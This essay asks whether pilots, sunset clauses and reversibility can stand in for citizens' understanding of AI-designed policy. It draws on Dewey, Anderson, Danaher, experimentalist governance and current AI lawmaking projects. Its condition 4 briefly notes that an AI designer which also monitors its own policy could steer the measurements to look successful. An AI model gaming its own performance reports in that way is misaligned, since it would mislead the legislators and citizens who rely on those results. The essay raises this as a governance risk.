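# Pilots, sunset clauses and reversibility as substitutes for understanding AI-designed policy

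## Approving an AI-designed policy that citizens cannot evaluate

Democracies put policies into force through ratification, a binding decision by citizens or their elected representatives. A policy is AI-designed if an AI system chose its main content, whoever then enacts it. Examples could include a tax schedule, a set of hospital admission rules or a formula for welfare payments. If the system weighed more factors than a person can consider at once, the people who must ratify the policy may be unable to judge beforehand whether it is good. One answer is to approve such a policy only on trial, running it for a fixed time or in a limited area and then keeping or repealing it based on the results.

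A vote on a policy ought to express a judgement about it, and judging a policy before anyone tries it seems to require understanding why it should work. Understanding comes in degrees, and few voters have much of it even for ordinary laws. Someone who votes for a carbon tax has probably not read the bill, but the reasons for the tax are available for people to argue about. An opposition party can attack them, a newspaper can check the arithmetic, and the voter can rely on whichever she trusts. With an AI-designed policy, she may have nobody to rely on, because no minister or expert can say why the system chose this version over a slightly different one. A yes vote then mostly expresses trust in the designer rather than a judgement about the policy.

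### The threat of algocracy

The best-known argument that reliance on algorithms threatens political legitimacy comes from the philosopher John Danaher. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he defines an algocracy as a system of governance in which algorithms structure and constrain the ways people can take part. He argues that legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them, and that growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits both. He models his argument on David Estlund's about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund argues that even if some group really does have better access to the right outcomes, its authority must still rest on reasons the governed can follow. The same applies to an algorithm that gets better results, and its claim to authority is probably weaker, since experts can at least try to explain themselves.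 Danaher considers the reply that citizens need only a rough idea of how a system works. They might know, for example, that a tax-auditing system picks out the people most likely to be evading tax, but not which factors trigger it. He thinks this fails to respect them as moral equals. People whom the state coerces must be able to examine and challenge the factors that make the system work, though they need not master every detail.

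A successful trial gives citizens good evidence that a policy achieves the outcomes they prefer, but Danaher holds that knowing this is not enough. That is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to substitute trials for understanding. However, he counts both outcomes and procedures towards legitimacy, and he grants that algorithmic systems may improve outcomes and sometimes, by removing human bias, procedures too. The loss of understanding must therefore be weighed against these gains. A policy that a parliament ratifies also involves more human participation than an automated audit does.

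In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public. He also doubts that these constraints bind algorithmic decision-makers in the way they bind human ones. One can accept the first claim without the second, and the first is more useful here. If the harm of opacity lies in its effects on people, a trial could reveal at least some of it.

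### Better explanations

The alternative is to restore citizens' understanding of policy. Boehmer (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Algorithmic Governance*, distinguishes two meanings of "transparency". A government can publish the code and the data, which helps experts a little and ordinary citizens hardly at all. Or it can attach to each decision an explanation that people can check without following the computation, a kind of "verification code" for the result.

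His example is participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. The usual procedure funds the projects with the most approvals until the money runs out, which can leave minorities with nothing. A newer rule, the Method of Equal Shares, is provably fairer but very hard to work through by hand. It can also behave oddly, since an unfunded project might win funding if one of its own supporters abstains. Residents can still check a result for fairness. Each voter starts with the same amount of virtual money, and the explanation shows a way of spending it in which the supporters of each funded project cover its cost together and the supporters of each unfunded project have too little left to pay for it.

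The check works because proportionality is a property of the budget itself and can be inspected when the decision is made. No certificate available at the time of the vote can establish the merit of a welfare formula, because that depends on what people do after the formula takes effect.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, is more hopeful that AI can provide useful explanations. He argues that government needs expertise to handle complex problems, but that this expertise makes its actions hard for courts, Congress and the public to oversee, which he calls the capability-accountability trap. AI could ease this problem by translating technical material and identifying the assumptions behind an agency's conclusions. Danaher had already considered a similar idea, a private AI assistant that explains other algorithms to citizens, and doubted it. Most people could not build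 their own assistant, so they would depend on whoever did, and they might end up deferring to the assistant without understanding any more than before. An explanation can still be useful without giving people a full understanding. For example, if it shows that a formula pays less to people with foreign surnames, they can reject the formula without a pilot.

### What AI does in lawmaking today

Legislators have already passed text that AI wrote. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously adopted an ordinance on replacing water meters that a councillor had produced with ChatGPT. He disclosed this only afterwards. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* describes the ordinance as the first enacted law known to have come from an AI system.

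The United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies whose citizens do not directly elect legislators, has the most ambitious programme. In April 2025 Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to suggest regular updates to the law and speed up the issuing of legislation by up to 70%. A government white paper released in January 2026 sets out a "digital twin" of the country's regulation, a live model that would propose amendments and simulate their effects on the economy and society, according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). In September the cabinet approved 32 AI assistants to analyse policies, assess their impact and make recommendations to ministers, as Al Amir reported in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season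 begins* (2026).

The drafting system is not finished. Maryam Al Hammadi, the secretary-general of the cabinet, said in a speech that the government aims to open it to public bodies, legislators and lawyers next year, and that specialists will review its drafts (Al Bayan, *مريم الحمادي*, 20 November 2026). In January, she had insisted that authority must stay "firmly human" (WAM, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026).

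In November 2026 members of Kazakhstan's parliament, the Qurultay, presented a complete draft law on children's digital safety that they had written with a platform named AI-Quryltai. AI-Quryltai's legal model draws on a database of more than 800,000 legal acts. The bill contains more than 120 amendments, including parental controls on every platform and compulsory labelling of apps and games. Qazinform's *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill* quotes Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva, the deputy who heads the parliament's AI laboratory, as saying that AI "does not determine the content of public policy". She said the drafting deputies reviewed and refined everything AI-Quryltai proposed, and the bill then went to the government for review. In the same report, the deputy speaker, Dinara Zakiyeva, credits AI-Quryltai with helping to develop the measures themselves. The two statements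 are compatible, but they show how hard it can be to separate drafting a policy from designing one.

Abu Dhabi's Machine-Readable Government project is more modest than its publicity suggests, because it does not change the content of the rules, at least initially. The project, which the emirate and OpenAI announced on 9 November 2026, converts existing rules into a form that AI systems can apply to permits and certificates, with each result traceable to the clause behind it. The first application, already in use, covers food imports. Gulf News reports that officials remain responsible for final decisions, and that the government does not intend the system to decide autonomously in cases that materially affect people's rights, eligibility or access to essential services.

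Most other uses are clerical. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes British officials using AI to sort more than 50,000 consultation responses by theme, the Italian Senate using it to group similar amendments, and New Zealand's drafting office testing it for explanatory notes. But the volume of machine-written text is growing. The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* cites an analysis that found AI text in a third of the laws proposed in Norway's legislature.

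Officials in Kazakhstan and Abu Dhabi keep the decision with humans, the Emirati government promises to do the same, and fully AI-designed policy is still largely prospective. However, these accounts come mainly from the governments running the projects, and a deputy can have authority over 120 amendments without understanding all of them. Schneier on Security warns of what the political scientist Amy McKay has termed "microlegislation", loopholes that readers may miss in a law's text until their impact is felt. When the text hides what a law does, observing the law in operation may be a better way to find out.

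### The loop

Provisional adoption means approving a policy for a limited time or area, then deciding by a set date, the review date, whether to keep, change or end it. This makes ratification a cycle of approving the policy provisionally, trying it, measuring what happens, judging the results and making that decision. A changed policy can go through the cycle again.

The philosopher John Dewey argued a century ago for judging policies by their results. Legislatures have long used sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, and governments run pilots, which test a policy on part of the population before a decision about the whole. These devices normally supplement an argument about why a policy should work, but for an AI-designed policy they might have to take on the new role of replacing that argument.

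Citizens make two judgements in the loop, and neither requires them to understand how the policy works. At the start they decide whether the trial is worth its risks and what would count as success, and at the review date they decide whether the policy has succeeded. The definition of success cannot be left to the designer by default. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that there is no established science for deciding which goal a society should optimise for. Citizens are as well placed as anyone to choose that goal.

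An invented example will make this concrete. A country pays its unemployed a fixed share of their previous wage. An AI system designs a replacement: a formula that sets each jobless person's benefit from hundreds of variables, such as age, work history, rent, health, the number of dependants and the vacancies within reach. Its stated purpose is to get people into lasting work sooner without making anyone poor. The ministry can publish every line of the formula, but the variables interact, and nobody can say why one claimant gets 212 a week while her neighbour, who seems to be in much the same position, gets 187. The government proposes a three-year trial, at the end of which parliament must keep, change or end the scheme. (This is well beyond anything the Abu Dhabi project would permit, since it bears directly on what people are entitled to.)

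### Eight conditions

A voter who understood the formula could predict whom it would hurt, how it would work once it covered the whole country, and what might go wrong in ten years. Without that understanding, the public has to learn these things from the trial or be able to fix the problems afterwards. The loop therefore works only if eight conditions are met, and a trial that meets seven can still fail on the eighth, for example if it measures a harm perfectly but the harm can't be undone.

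1. Results must be attributable to the policy. If exports boom during the three years, unemployment will fall whatever the formula does. Parliament needs to know what would have happened to the same people under the old rules, which usually means having comparable people who stayed on them.

2. The trial must be permissible. Some claimants will receive less than they would have done, and a person with no other income can hardly decline to take part. A trial can be very informative and still be something that a state may not do to people.

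3. Its results must carry over to full scale. Suppose that 10,000 claimants on the formula find work faster. They may have done so by reaching vacancies ahead of other jobseekers, an advantage that disappears once everyone is on it.

4. The designer must not be able to steer the measurements. A formula can improve the count of people leaving unemployment by making them give up claiming. The risk grows if the system that designed the policy also reports on how it is doing, and existing plans already point that way. The Emirati system is to propose drafts and also assess the impact of laws in real time, and Qazinform's *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform* lists the monitoring of adopted laws among the platform's five functions.

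5. Voters must judge the results well. Most of them will never claim the benefit. They may reward the formula for a recovery it had no part in, or turn against it over one badly treated family on the evening news, and their representatives will notice either way.

6. Repeal must be politically possible. After three years there will be claimants who do better under the formula and will fight to keep it. The ministry may have dismissed the staff who ran the old scheme. Where the law permits repeal but beneficiaries or sunk costs prevent it, the policy has become entrenched, and the vote at the review date is a formality.

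7. Effects must be undoable. Repeal can restore the old payments from the following month. It does not give a family back the home it lost when the formula cut its benefit. An effect of this kind, which repealing the policy leaves in place, is irreversible.

8. Effects must show before the review date. The time between adopting a policy and being able to observe an effect of it is the effect's latency. If the formula hurries people into poor jobs, the damage to their careers may take ten years to appear, and a parliament voting after three will have in front of it only the news that claimants found work sooner.

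## Dewey's argument for judging policies by their results

John Dewey (1859–1952) belonged to the American school of pragmatism, which tests ideas by the difference they make in practice. He preferred to call his outlook "experimentalism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy*, he held that inquiry starts when settled ways of doing things run into trouble, and that the solutions it reaches are always provisional. He thought this was as true of ethics and politics as of engineering.

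Dewey made the political case for judging policies by their results in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), partly to answer the journalist Walter Lippmann. Lippmann had compared the private citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row, who knows that the events on stage affect him but can't follow them. Modern government involves technical questions that most people have neither the time nor the information to settle, so Lippmann wanted to leave them to responsible administrators. The public would step in only occasionally, supporting those in office when things seemed to be going well and replacing them when they didn't. Citizens facing an AI-designed benefit formula are in a worse position than Lippmann's spectator, because the administrators can't understand the formula either.

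### Where the shoe pinches

Dewey's answer runs through the book's last chapter, *The Problem of Method*. Put in order, its steps are these:

1. A policy is a working hypothesis about what will solve a problem.
2. Its consequences fall unevenly across the population.
3. The people who live with those consequences know where they hurt.
4. The public's judgement of the consequences can therefore correct what experts design.

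When Dewey called policies hypotheses, he meant that governments should watch the effects of their policies closely and be ready to revise them. He was not thinking mainly of laboratory experiments. He was criticizing people who decide what must be done from a doctrine such as individualism or collectivism, without looking first. He also thought that no social theory could replace this testing, because people act on what they learn about society and thereby change it. If economists understood booms and slumps, governments would at once try to smooth them out, and the old pattern would no longer hold. The same problem applies to an AI system that predicts how unemployed people respond to their benefits, since claimants will work out how the formula treats them and adjust.

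Dewey says less in this chapter about how unevenly consequences fall, a point the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes explicitly in *The epistemology of democracy* (2006). A complex policy affects people differently according to where they live, what work they do, and their class, age, sex and race. Each person knows best how it affects her and those close to her, so information about the effects is spread among the people affected.

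Dewey compares this kind of knowledge to that of a person wearing a shoe, who "knows best that it pinches and where it pinches", even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to fix it. Dewey argues that experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve, and that voting, though crude, forces people into the discussion that reveals those needs. Festenstein, in *Does Dewey have an “epistemic argument” for democracy?*, points out that this reply to Lippmann gives only those administrators who want to meet the public's needs a reason to let the public speak, since they would otherwise defeat their own purpose.

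Dewey had two further replies to critics with a low opinion of voters. First, if the masses were as ignorant and fickle as the critics claimed, they would be even less fit to submit quietly to experts than to share in government. Second, people's judgement depends on the facts and tools they have. A mechanic less gifted than Isaac Newton can talk of ohms and amperes, which Newton could not. Dewey wrote that we cannot tell how well the public can judge until inquiry and publicity replace secrecy and propaganda.

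Dewey confines experts to finding facts and denies that their expertise lies in framing policies. Citizens need only be able to "judge of the bearing of the knowledge supplied by others upon common concerns". That role for citizens seems to suit the loop, but an AI-designed policy is one that the expert has framed. Dewey's shoemaker fits the case better because he decides how to make the repair, so anyone who cites Dewey in support of AI-designed policy is relying on the shoemaker.

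The shoe analogy also makes the wearer's task look easier than it usually is in politics. A tight shoe hurts at once, and the wearer knows the cause. A claimant on 187 a week knows that she can't pay her rent, but not whether she would have had a job by now under the old rules. Her complaint is good evidence that something is wrong, but much weaker evidence about the cause.

### Anderson's three models

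Anderson wants to know how democracies manage to gather scattered information and put it to use, and she compares three accounts.

The oldest is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. It concerns a vote between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose that voters decide independently, that each votes for the option she believes to be correct, and that each has the same probability *p* of being right. For an odd number *n* of voters, the probability that the majority is right is

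P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of picking k voters out of n. If *p* is above one half, P(n) approaches 1 as the electorate grows. With *p* at 0.55, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 voters more than 99.9% of the time.

Under the same formula, a million voters do no better than a coin toss when *p* is exactly one half, and adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong when *p* is lower. Citizens who must approve an opaque formula before anyone has tried it may have no better than even odds of being right. Their votes are also not independent if they all rely on the same designer's reputation.

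Anderson also objects that the theorem works for voters who all know the same sorts of thing, whereas much of the case for democracy rests on their knowing different things. It treats influence between voters as a threat, although a free press and public debate are part of what makes a system democratic. It also covers only the moment of voting and gives no reason to hold later elections, since a majority that is almost infallible would not need them.

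Her counterexample is Medicare Part D, the American programme that covers prescription drugs for the elderly. When Congress enacted it, most people thought old people went without medicines because they lacked money. Few foresaw that numerous subsidised private plans, each with its own rules and list of drugs, would confuse the people they were meant to help, many of whom had dementia, or that nursing homes would face much higher administrative costs. Anyone could read the law, but this ordinary kind of understanding did not prevent the mistake, which the elderly and their nursing homes discovered through their experience of the programme.

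The "diversity trumps ability" theorem, which Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, comes closer to what Anderson wants. It applies to problems that no single person can solve every time. Each solver improves an answer until she gets stuck. Solvers who think differently get stuck in different places, so one can continue from where another has stopped. Under these conditions, a group chosen at random from a large enough pool outperforms a group of the best individual solvers. The theorem treats discussion and diversity as strengths, but Anderson still objects that it has no place for universal inclusion as something owed to people, or for elections and other ways to change course after a decision has gone wrong.

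*Epistemic Democracy Without Truth* (Fuerstein, 2019) adds an objection that matters more for AI. In both theorems, voters are valuable only as a means of finding a correct answer. If a small, well-chosen group did better, neither theorem would give a reason to consult everyone else. The same would be true if an AI system reliably outperformed the crowd.

Anderson turns to Dewey for what is missing. In his account, citizens first imagine how possible solutions would work out, then act on one and look at the results. If the policy fails to solve the problem, or solves it by creating a worse one, they should treat this as a scientist treats a failed prediction. News of such failures reaches officials through elections, petitions, protests, opinion polls and a sceptical press. Officials listen to complaints because people can vote, and they learn from the complaints why people voted as they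 did.

This makes dissent useful even after a decision. Anderson prefers majority rule to consensus partly because a consensus implies that the group has met every objection, which puts pressure on doubters to keep quiet. A majority can outvote a minority without claiming to have answered its objections, so the minority can remain as a loyal opposition and watch for the problems it predicted. In a three-year trial of the benefit formula, the people who voted against it would have the strongest motive to look for families it had harmed.

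Her longer example comes from Bina Agarwal's research on community forestry groups in India and Nepal. Villages set up these groups to manage common forests that overuse had, in many places, reduced to twigs and monsoon grass. Within five to seven years the forests were flourishing, biodiversity had recovered and village incomes had risen. But about half the groups Agarwal surveyed had banned collecting firewood and fodder, which was women's work. Women who had spent one or two hours a day gathering wood now spent four or five, and some took their daughters out of school to help. Others burned dung and leaves, which need constant tending and fill the house with smoke. On average, women made up less than 10% of the groups' members.

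A five-year review of tree cover and income would have renewed the ban, and a vote of the members very likely would have too. The women forced a response by defying the guards and breaking the rules. Some groups then put women on their patrols, which made the patrols more effective and the rules more acceptable.

Anderson offers the village case study as an illustration, and one case cannot show that Dewey's model beats its rivals everywhere. The case does show how a policy can pass its test because the people it hurts have no part in judging the results. It also complicates Dewey's shoe analogy, because the women knew something about the remedy as well as the problem. They knew which species made good fuel, where people went to cut it and how much wood the forest could spare. Outside specialists agreed with them that it could spare far more than many groups allowed.

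### What citizens still have to understand

Even if Dewey is right that the public can judge results, this doesn't prove that the public can do without understanding, though his view of causation gives that inference some support. In *The Problem of Method* he writes that knowing cause and effect means knowing how one change goes with another, and that appeals to underlying forces lead social inquiry astray. On this view a parliament could know that the formula gets people into work without knowing why it pays one claimant 212 and her neighbour 187.

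But Dewey also wanted inquirers to trace particular histories. Someone has to discover, for example, that a claimant lost 30 a week, fell behind with the rent, moved in with her sister in another town and was recorded as no longer needing help. This is also a form of understanding, of what happened to people instead of what the designer was thinking, and a single employment figure at the end of three years does not provide it.

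Citizens must also say what the problem is. Fuerstein gives the example of workers who have lost their jobs to machines or foreign competition. Economists tend to see the problem as lost income and suggest a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The payment would not replace the sense of purpose, or for some the companionship, that the job provided. In a trial that measured household income, the payment would appear to succeed, and only the workers could say what they still lacked.

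They may not know this until they have tried the policy. Dewey thought that people revise their ends as they learn what achieving them involves. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a walker who finds a giant rock on the path to the beach can look for another route, but can also ask how much the beach matters. Similarly, a country might learn from its trial that it cared less than it thought about getting people into work quickly and more about security. But a government with disappointing results would also want to change the criteria. A sensible compromise is to record the criteria at the start, report the results against them, and make anyone who wants different criteria at the review date argue for them in public.

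Revision demands the most understanding. Dewey's hypotheses are supposed to improve with testing. If an ordinary benefit rule hurts lodgers, officials can find the clause on rent and amend it. When a formula has hundreds of interacting variables, nobody may know what to amend. Parliament can then keep the formula, scrap it or ask the AI system for another, which will need its own trial. This is still learning, but it is slow and falls well short of the continuous revision around which the legal scholar Michael Dorf and the social theorist Charles Sabel later designed their experimentalist institutions.

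With a trial, citizens therefore do not need to follow the designer's reasoning, but they still have to do most of the other work of judging the policy, much of it at the review date. Dewey's argument does not settle whether voters do that work well, which is an empirical question.

### Whose standard of success?

Scholars disagree about whether Dewey was making an argument about knowledge at all. The historian Robert Westbrook and the philosopher Cheryl Misak doubt that he had much of one. Festenstein says the doubters find only "a set of hopeful but unsupported assertions", but thinks one can reconstruct an argument from Dewey's scattered remarks. It contains four claims, each broader than the last. The first is that experts who shut out the public defeat their own purpose. The second is that privilege distorts what everyone in a divided society can know, including the privileged, who invent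 flattering explanations of their position. The third is that solving problems well requires openness to evidence and criticism from anyone, which democracy provides. The fourth is that individuals develop fully only in a society where all take part on equal terms.

The argument for judging a policy by trial depends on Dewey's claims about experts, privilege and openness, but not on his ideal of full human development. This helps the argument, because that ideal has attracted the heaviest criticism.

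On Fuerstein's reading, Dewey holds that a policy is correct if citizens would find it satisfactory after living with it, with good information and time to reflect. Most theorists who defend democracy on grounds of knowledge assume instead that a decision's correctness doesn't depend on how people come to feel about it. For Dewey, citizens' present opinions can be wrong, so there is something to discover, but only their own considered judgement makes a policy correct. No elite could supply that judgement for them, and neither could an AI system, however well it predicted what they would say.

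Fuerstein illustrates this with same-sex marriage, which Americans opposed by 60% to 31% in 2004 and supported by 61% to 31% in 2019. The arguments for equality had hardly changed since the 1960s. He thinks people changed their minds because they had lived in a society where gay people had progressively more rights. He rightly presents the story as suggestive, since much else happened in those fifteen years and there was no comparison group. If he is right, a trial changes the people judging it as well as informing them. That can be a gain when experience dissolves a prejudice, but it can also mean that people have merely got used to something bad. Only the requirement of informed reflection distinguishes the two cases.

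Robert Talisse rejects Dewey's view of democracy in *A Farewell to Deweyan Democracy* (2011) because free people will always disagree, reasonably, about what makes a life go well. Dewey's democracy aims at "growth", which is one contestable moral ideal among many, and he argues that a state organised around it would impose that ideal on citizens who have good reason to refuse it. Levine, in *democracy as education, education for democracy*, raises the related doubt that Dewey's good society requires concern for everyone's whole wellbeing, and a community cannot derive that principle simply from a commitment to learning together.

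Citizens may agree on every measurement from a trial and still disagree about whether the policy worked. Suppose that under the formula people find jobs a month sooner but more families fall into arrears. One party will call this a success and another a disgrace. Dewey expected such disagreement. He wrote that differences over which policy to try would remain even when everyone reasoned experimentally, and he thought that people could resolve conflicts between ethical traditions only in practice, if at all.

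Anderson's account contains a better reply. She holds that a law's success depends partly on facts outside politics, such as whether pollution falls, and partly on what the public decides, through fair procedures, about which problems count and which side effects it will accept. On this view, citizens can disagree about the standard as long as they have a fair way to adopt one for the time being, and the outvoted remain free to say that it was the wrong one. This works fairly well for unemployment benefits, where nearly everyone wants more work and less poverty but people disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. It does little for abortion, where no trial could produce a result that both sides would accept as relevant.

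Karl Popper reached a similar position in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued for "piecemeal social engineering", reform that attacks the most urgent evils one at a time instead of building towards an ideal society. This requires less agreement, because people who will never agree about the good life can often agree that hunger or unemployment is an evil. Popper also wanted reforms kept small for a reason Dewey does not stress in this chapter, which is that if a government changes too much at once, nobody can tell which change produced which effect. An AI-designed formula could create this problem even in a single town, because it changes hundreds of things together.

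### Good results and the right to rule

Even if the trial succeeds by a standard everyone accepts, Danaher would still deny that good results alone give a policy authority over people. Similarly, feeding captives well does not give a kidnapper the right to hold them.

Political scientists call these two considerations input and output legitimacy, following Fritz Scharpf. A government has input legitimacy when its power comes from the people, above all through elections, and output legitimacy when it solves their problems. Engel (2026) recounts in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that theorists developed the idea of output legitimacy for the European Union, whose institutions answer to voters only partly and indirectly. Later writers added throughput legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the procedures for making and applying rules. Danaher's demand for comprehensible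 procedures is mostly a demand for throughput legitimacy.

Christoph Engel, a Max Planck legal scholar, and his colleagues tested how much people care about input for its own sake. In a laboratory experiment published in 2024, participants earned money by doing a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to charitable organisations from a list of ten. By default, a random draw chose the recipient. Participants could pay to replace the draw with a vote under one of three rules. Either the winner took everything, the three most popular organisations shared the money, or each organisation received a share that grew with its votes.

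The more influence a rule gave participants, the more they were willing to pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. Most participants also believed, correctly, that other people would choose organisations the participants themselves found acceptable. Engel concludes that they paid for the vote because it would send the money where they wanted it to go, rather than for the sake of having a say.

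This gives only weak support to the hope that good results will win people over, because the alternative to voting was a lottery. The experiment leaves open whether participants would have paid for a vote if a competent designer had been choosing for them. The participants were mostly students, and the stakes were a donation. Engel also separates the descriptive question of what people regard as legitimate from the question of what they have a duty to obey, and no experiment of this sort can answer the second.

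A more direct reply is that the loop's authority comes from votes, not from results. One vote opens the trial and another closes it, so each stage has its input, and the results supply reasons for the second vote. Anderson likewise holds that majority approval can make it legitimate to enact a law, but that only the consequences show whether the law works. The objection still applies to the trial period, when claimants live for three years under rules whose authority rests on a vote that mostly expressed trust.

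Engel notes that trust of that kind is easier to destroy than to build, and that transparency can damage it by making occasional mistakes widely known. A government that runs trials well routinely publishes its mistakes, so it may lose support that it would have kept by hiding them.

The reply also depends on parliament holding a real second vote. A law might instead keep the formula in force automatically if employment rises by a set amount. That would save time and protect the decision from a week of bad news coverage, but parliament would have voted only once, before anyone had seen the results.

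## Institutions built to revise policy as they learn

A parliament that votes at the start and end of a three-year trial has one chance to act on what it has learned. In *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (1998), Michael Dorf and Charles Sabel argued that governments should learn and change course all the time. Local bodies would be free to solve public problems in their own way, as long as they shared what they found with others facing similar problems. Dorf and Sabel called this democratic experimentalism and thought it was already emerging in fields such as nuclear safety, community policing and child protection. Sabel later developed the idea as "experimentalist governance" with the legal scholar William Simon and, for the European Union, with Jonathan Zeitlin.

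Dorf and Sabel took their philosophy from Dewey but thought he had said little about actual institutions. Ralston (2012), in *Dewey and Hayek on Democratic Experimentalism*, quotes their complaint that Dewey preferred to imagine "a public of scientist-poets" who read good newspapers and Walt Whitman. They found their institutional models in business, particularly Japanese manufacturing. In "benchmarking", for example, a firm surveys products and processes better than its own and picks out those it could copy and eventually surpass.

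### The cycle

*Democratic Experimentalism* (Sabel and Simon, 2017) describes an arrangement between a centre and local units, such as a national government and its states, or a school district and its schools. Together they set a broad goal, such as "adequate education", and provisional measures of progress. Each unit then chooses its own means, and in return must report its results regularly and let others compare them with those of units that tried something else. It must also explain what it did, and show that it considered alternatives and is either making progress or changing its approach in a plausible way. The centre and the units then revise the methods, the measures and, if necessary, the goal, and the cycle starts again.

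In this cycle, one region would choose the benefit formula. Another might hire more job advisers, and a third might pay the old benefit for longer. Officials would compare several policies at once, whereas parliament would learn from a simple trial only whether the formula did better than the old rules. Each region would also have to explain why it thought its own policy had worked or failed.

Such comparisons are usually weaker causal evidence than a well-run trial, because regions that choose different policies also differ in other ways. *The Institutional Configuration of Deweyan Democracy* (Simon, 2012) describes some partial remedies. New York City reports each school's results alongside those of schools whose pupils have similar backgrounds and earlier attainment. When a few American states published death rates for certain operations, surgeons reportedly began avoiding high-risk patients,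 and officials then adjusted the rates for patients' risk.

Sabel and Simon tie the cycle to uncertainty, meaning that people cannot foresee the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. In ordinary delegation, a legislature knows what it wants and checks whether an agency has done it. Under uncertainty, the legislature doesn't yet know in detail what it wants, because that depends on facts nobody has discovered, so a fixed rule would lock in a guess. In *Experimentalist governance*, Sabel and Zeitlin apply the same reasoning to international rules for trade in food and forest products. Sabel and Simon concede that stable, general rules may still be appropriate in some cases. But an AI-designed policy adds some uncertainty, because even in a steady labour market nobody could predict how the formula would treat an unusual claimant.

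### Child welfare in Utah

Simon's examples of constant re-examination include a way of reviewing child protection cases that began in Alabama and spread to about a dozen states. Utah adopted it after a legal settlement largely failed. Lawyers had sued the state over its treatment of abused and neglected children, and the 1994 settlement set out in detail what the child welfare agency had to do. Four years later, funding and the number of caseworkers had both risen by more than half, but the agency had made almost no progress on most of the settlement's measures. One clause required a mental health assessment for every child, including babies, and the parties took a long time to change it.

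The parties started again with a set of broad principles and a yearly review of individual cases. The reviewers sampled 72 of about 1,500 cases in Salt Lake City and 24 from each of four smaller regions. They worked in pairs and spent about two days on a case, reading the file and interviewing the child, the family, the carers and often a teacher. They scored both the child's situation and the agency's work from 1 to 6. The lowest acceptable score was 4, and a case could not pass if the child was unsafe.

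The reviewers then had to defend their scores to one another. One pair gave high marks to a team looking after a large, strong autistic boy because the team had helped his school develop a safe way of restraining him. The school had recently restrained him five times. Another reviewer, who had experience with older autistic children, pointed out that the boy had fewer outbursts at home, although he spent more time there and his carer had less training. Perhaps the school was too quick to restrain him, or was missing whatever upset him. The team had not considered this, and its score went down.

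Scores also led to changes across the state. Children placed with relatives were doing worse than other foster children, so administrators reviewed more of these cases. They found that caseworkers favoured placements with relatives too strongly and then gave the relatives too little help, treating them like parents who already knew the child. The agency changed its guidelines and offered relatives more training and support, and its director reported better results. For several years, children in the western region whom the agency supervised at home scored lower than those in foster care. Staff there had underestimated the risk that parents would abuse their children again. They began to consult colleagues who investigated serious abuse, the region retrained its workers, and by 2006 the gap had closed.

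In the northern region, reviewers found the agency's work acceptable in 14 of 24 cases (58%) in the 2003 fiscal year and 23 of 24 (96%) in 2007, a rise unlikely to be due to chance in the sampling. The share of children with acceptable prospects of a permanent home rose from 42% to 88%. However, the children's overall situation was already acceptable in every case sampled in 2003, so the gains were mostly in how the agency worked. There was no comparison group, the scores were not adjusted for the difficulty of the cases, and nobody followed the children into later life.

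*David C. Lawsuit Transforms Utah's Child Welfare System*, the National Center for Youth Law's account from the plaintiffs' side, reports that the state ran the system for eighteen months without active oversight and passed a final review before the lawsuit was dismissed on 31 December 2008. The organisation that carried out the final review had also developed the method, and the scholars who have written most about Utah had served on its review teams. There is good evidence that the agency learned to find and correct its own mistakes, but weaker evidence that children's lives improved as a result.

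### Clean water in Europe

*Learning from Difference* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2007) finds the same pattern in European Union policies ranging from food safety to fundamental rights. One shared goal it cites is "good water status", which the Water Framework Directive set in 2000. Each country decides how to reach this goal, but must have a plan for each river basin and update it every six years.

"Good" means different things for a mountain stream and a lowland lake, so countries developed their own scales, based largely on the plants and animals living in the water. Experts from countries with similar waters then compared the scales, and countries moved any boundaries on their scales that were out of line with the others. This made it harder for a government to succeed by rating its own waters generously.

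The results were disappointing. By the original deadline of 2015, fewer than half of Europe's surface waters had good ecological status. A river fails if it does badly on any one of several tests, so that figure leaves out some improvement. Even so, comparing countries seems to have improved the measurement of water quality more than water quality itself.

### Accountability without fixed rules

In a conventional bureaucracy, superiors hold officials to account by checking whether they followed the rules. An auditor of child welfare cases would check whether the file contained a plan, whereas Utah's reviewers asked whether the plan suited the child. Caseworkers had wide discretion but knew they might have to defend their choices to people who understood the work. The rules recorded lessons from earlier reviews. For example, reviewers at first disagreed about whether a father's violence towards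 the mother counted as a danger to the child, but they soon agreed to presume that it did if the child saw the violence or knew about it.

In what Sabel and Simon call a rolling rule regime, officials may break a rule when following it would defeat its purpose, but they must report doing so, and if reviewers agree with them, the rule changes. Many European regimes have a similar norm of "comply or explain", under which a member state must either follow the common rule or explain how its own approach serves the purpose at least as well. Teams of experts from other states often review each state's performance.

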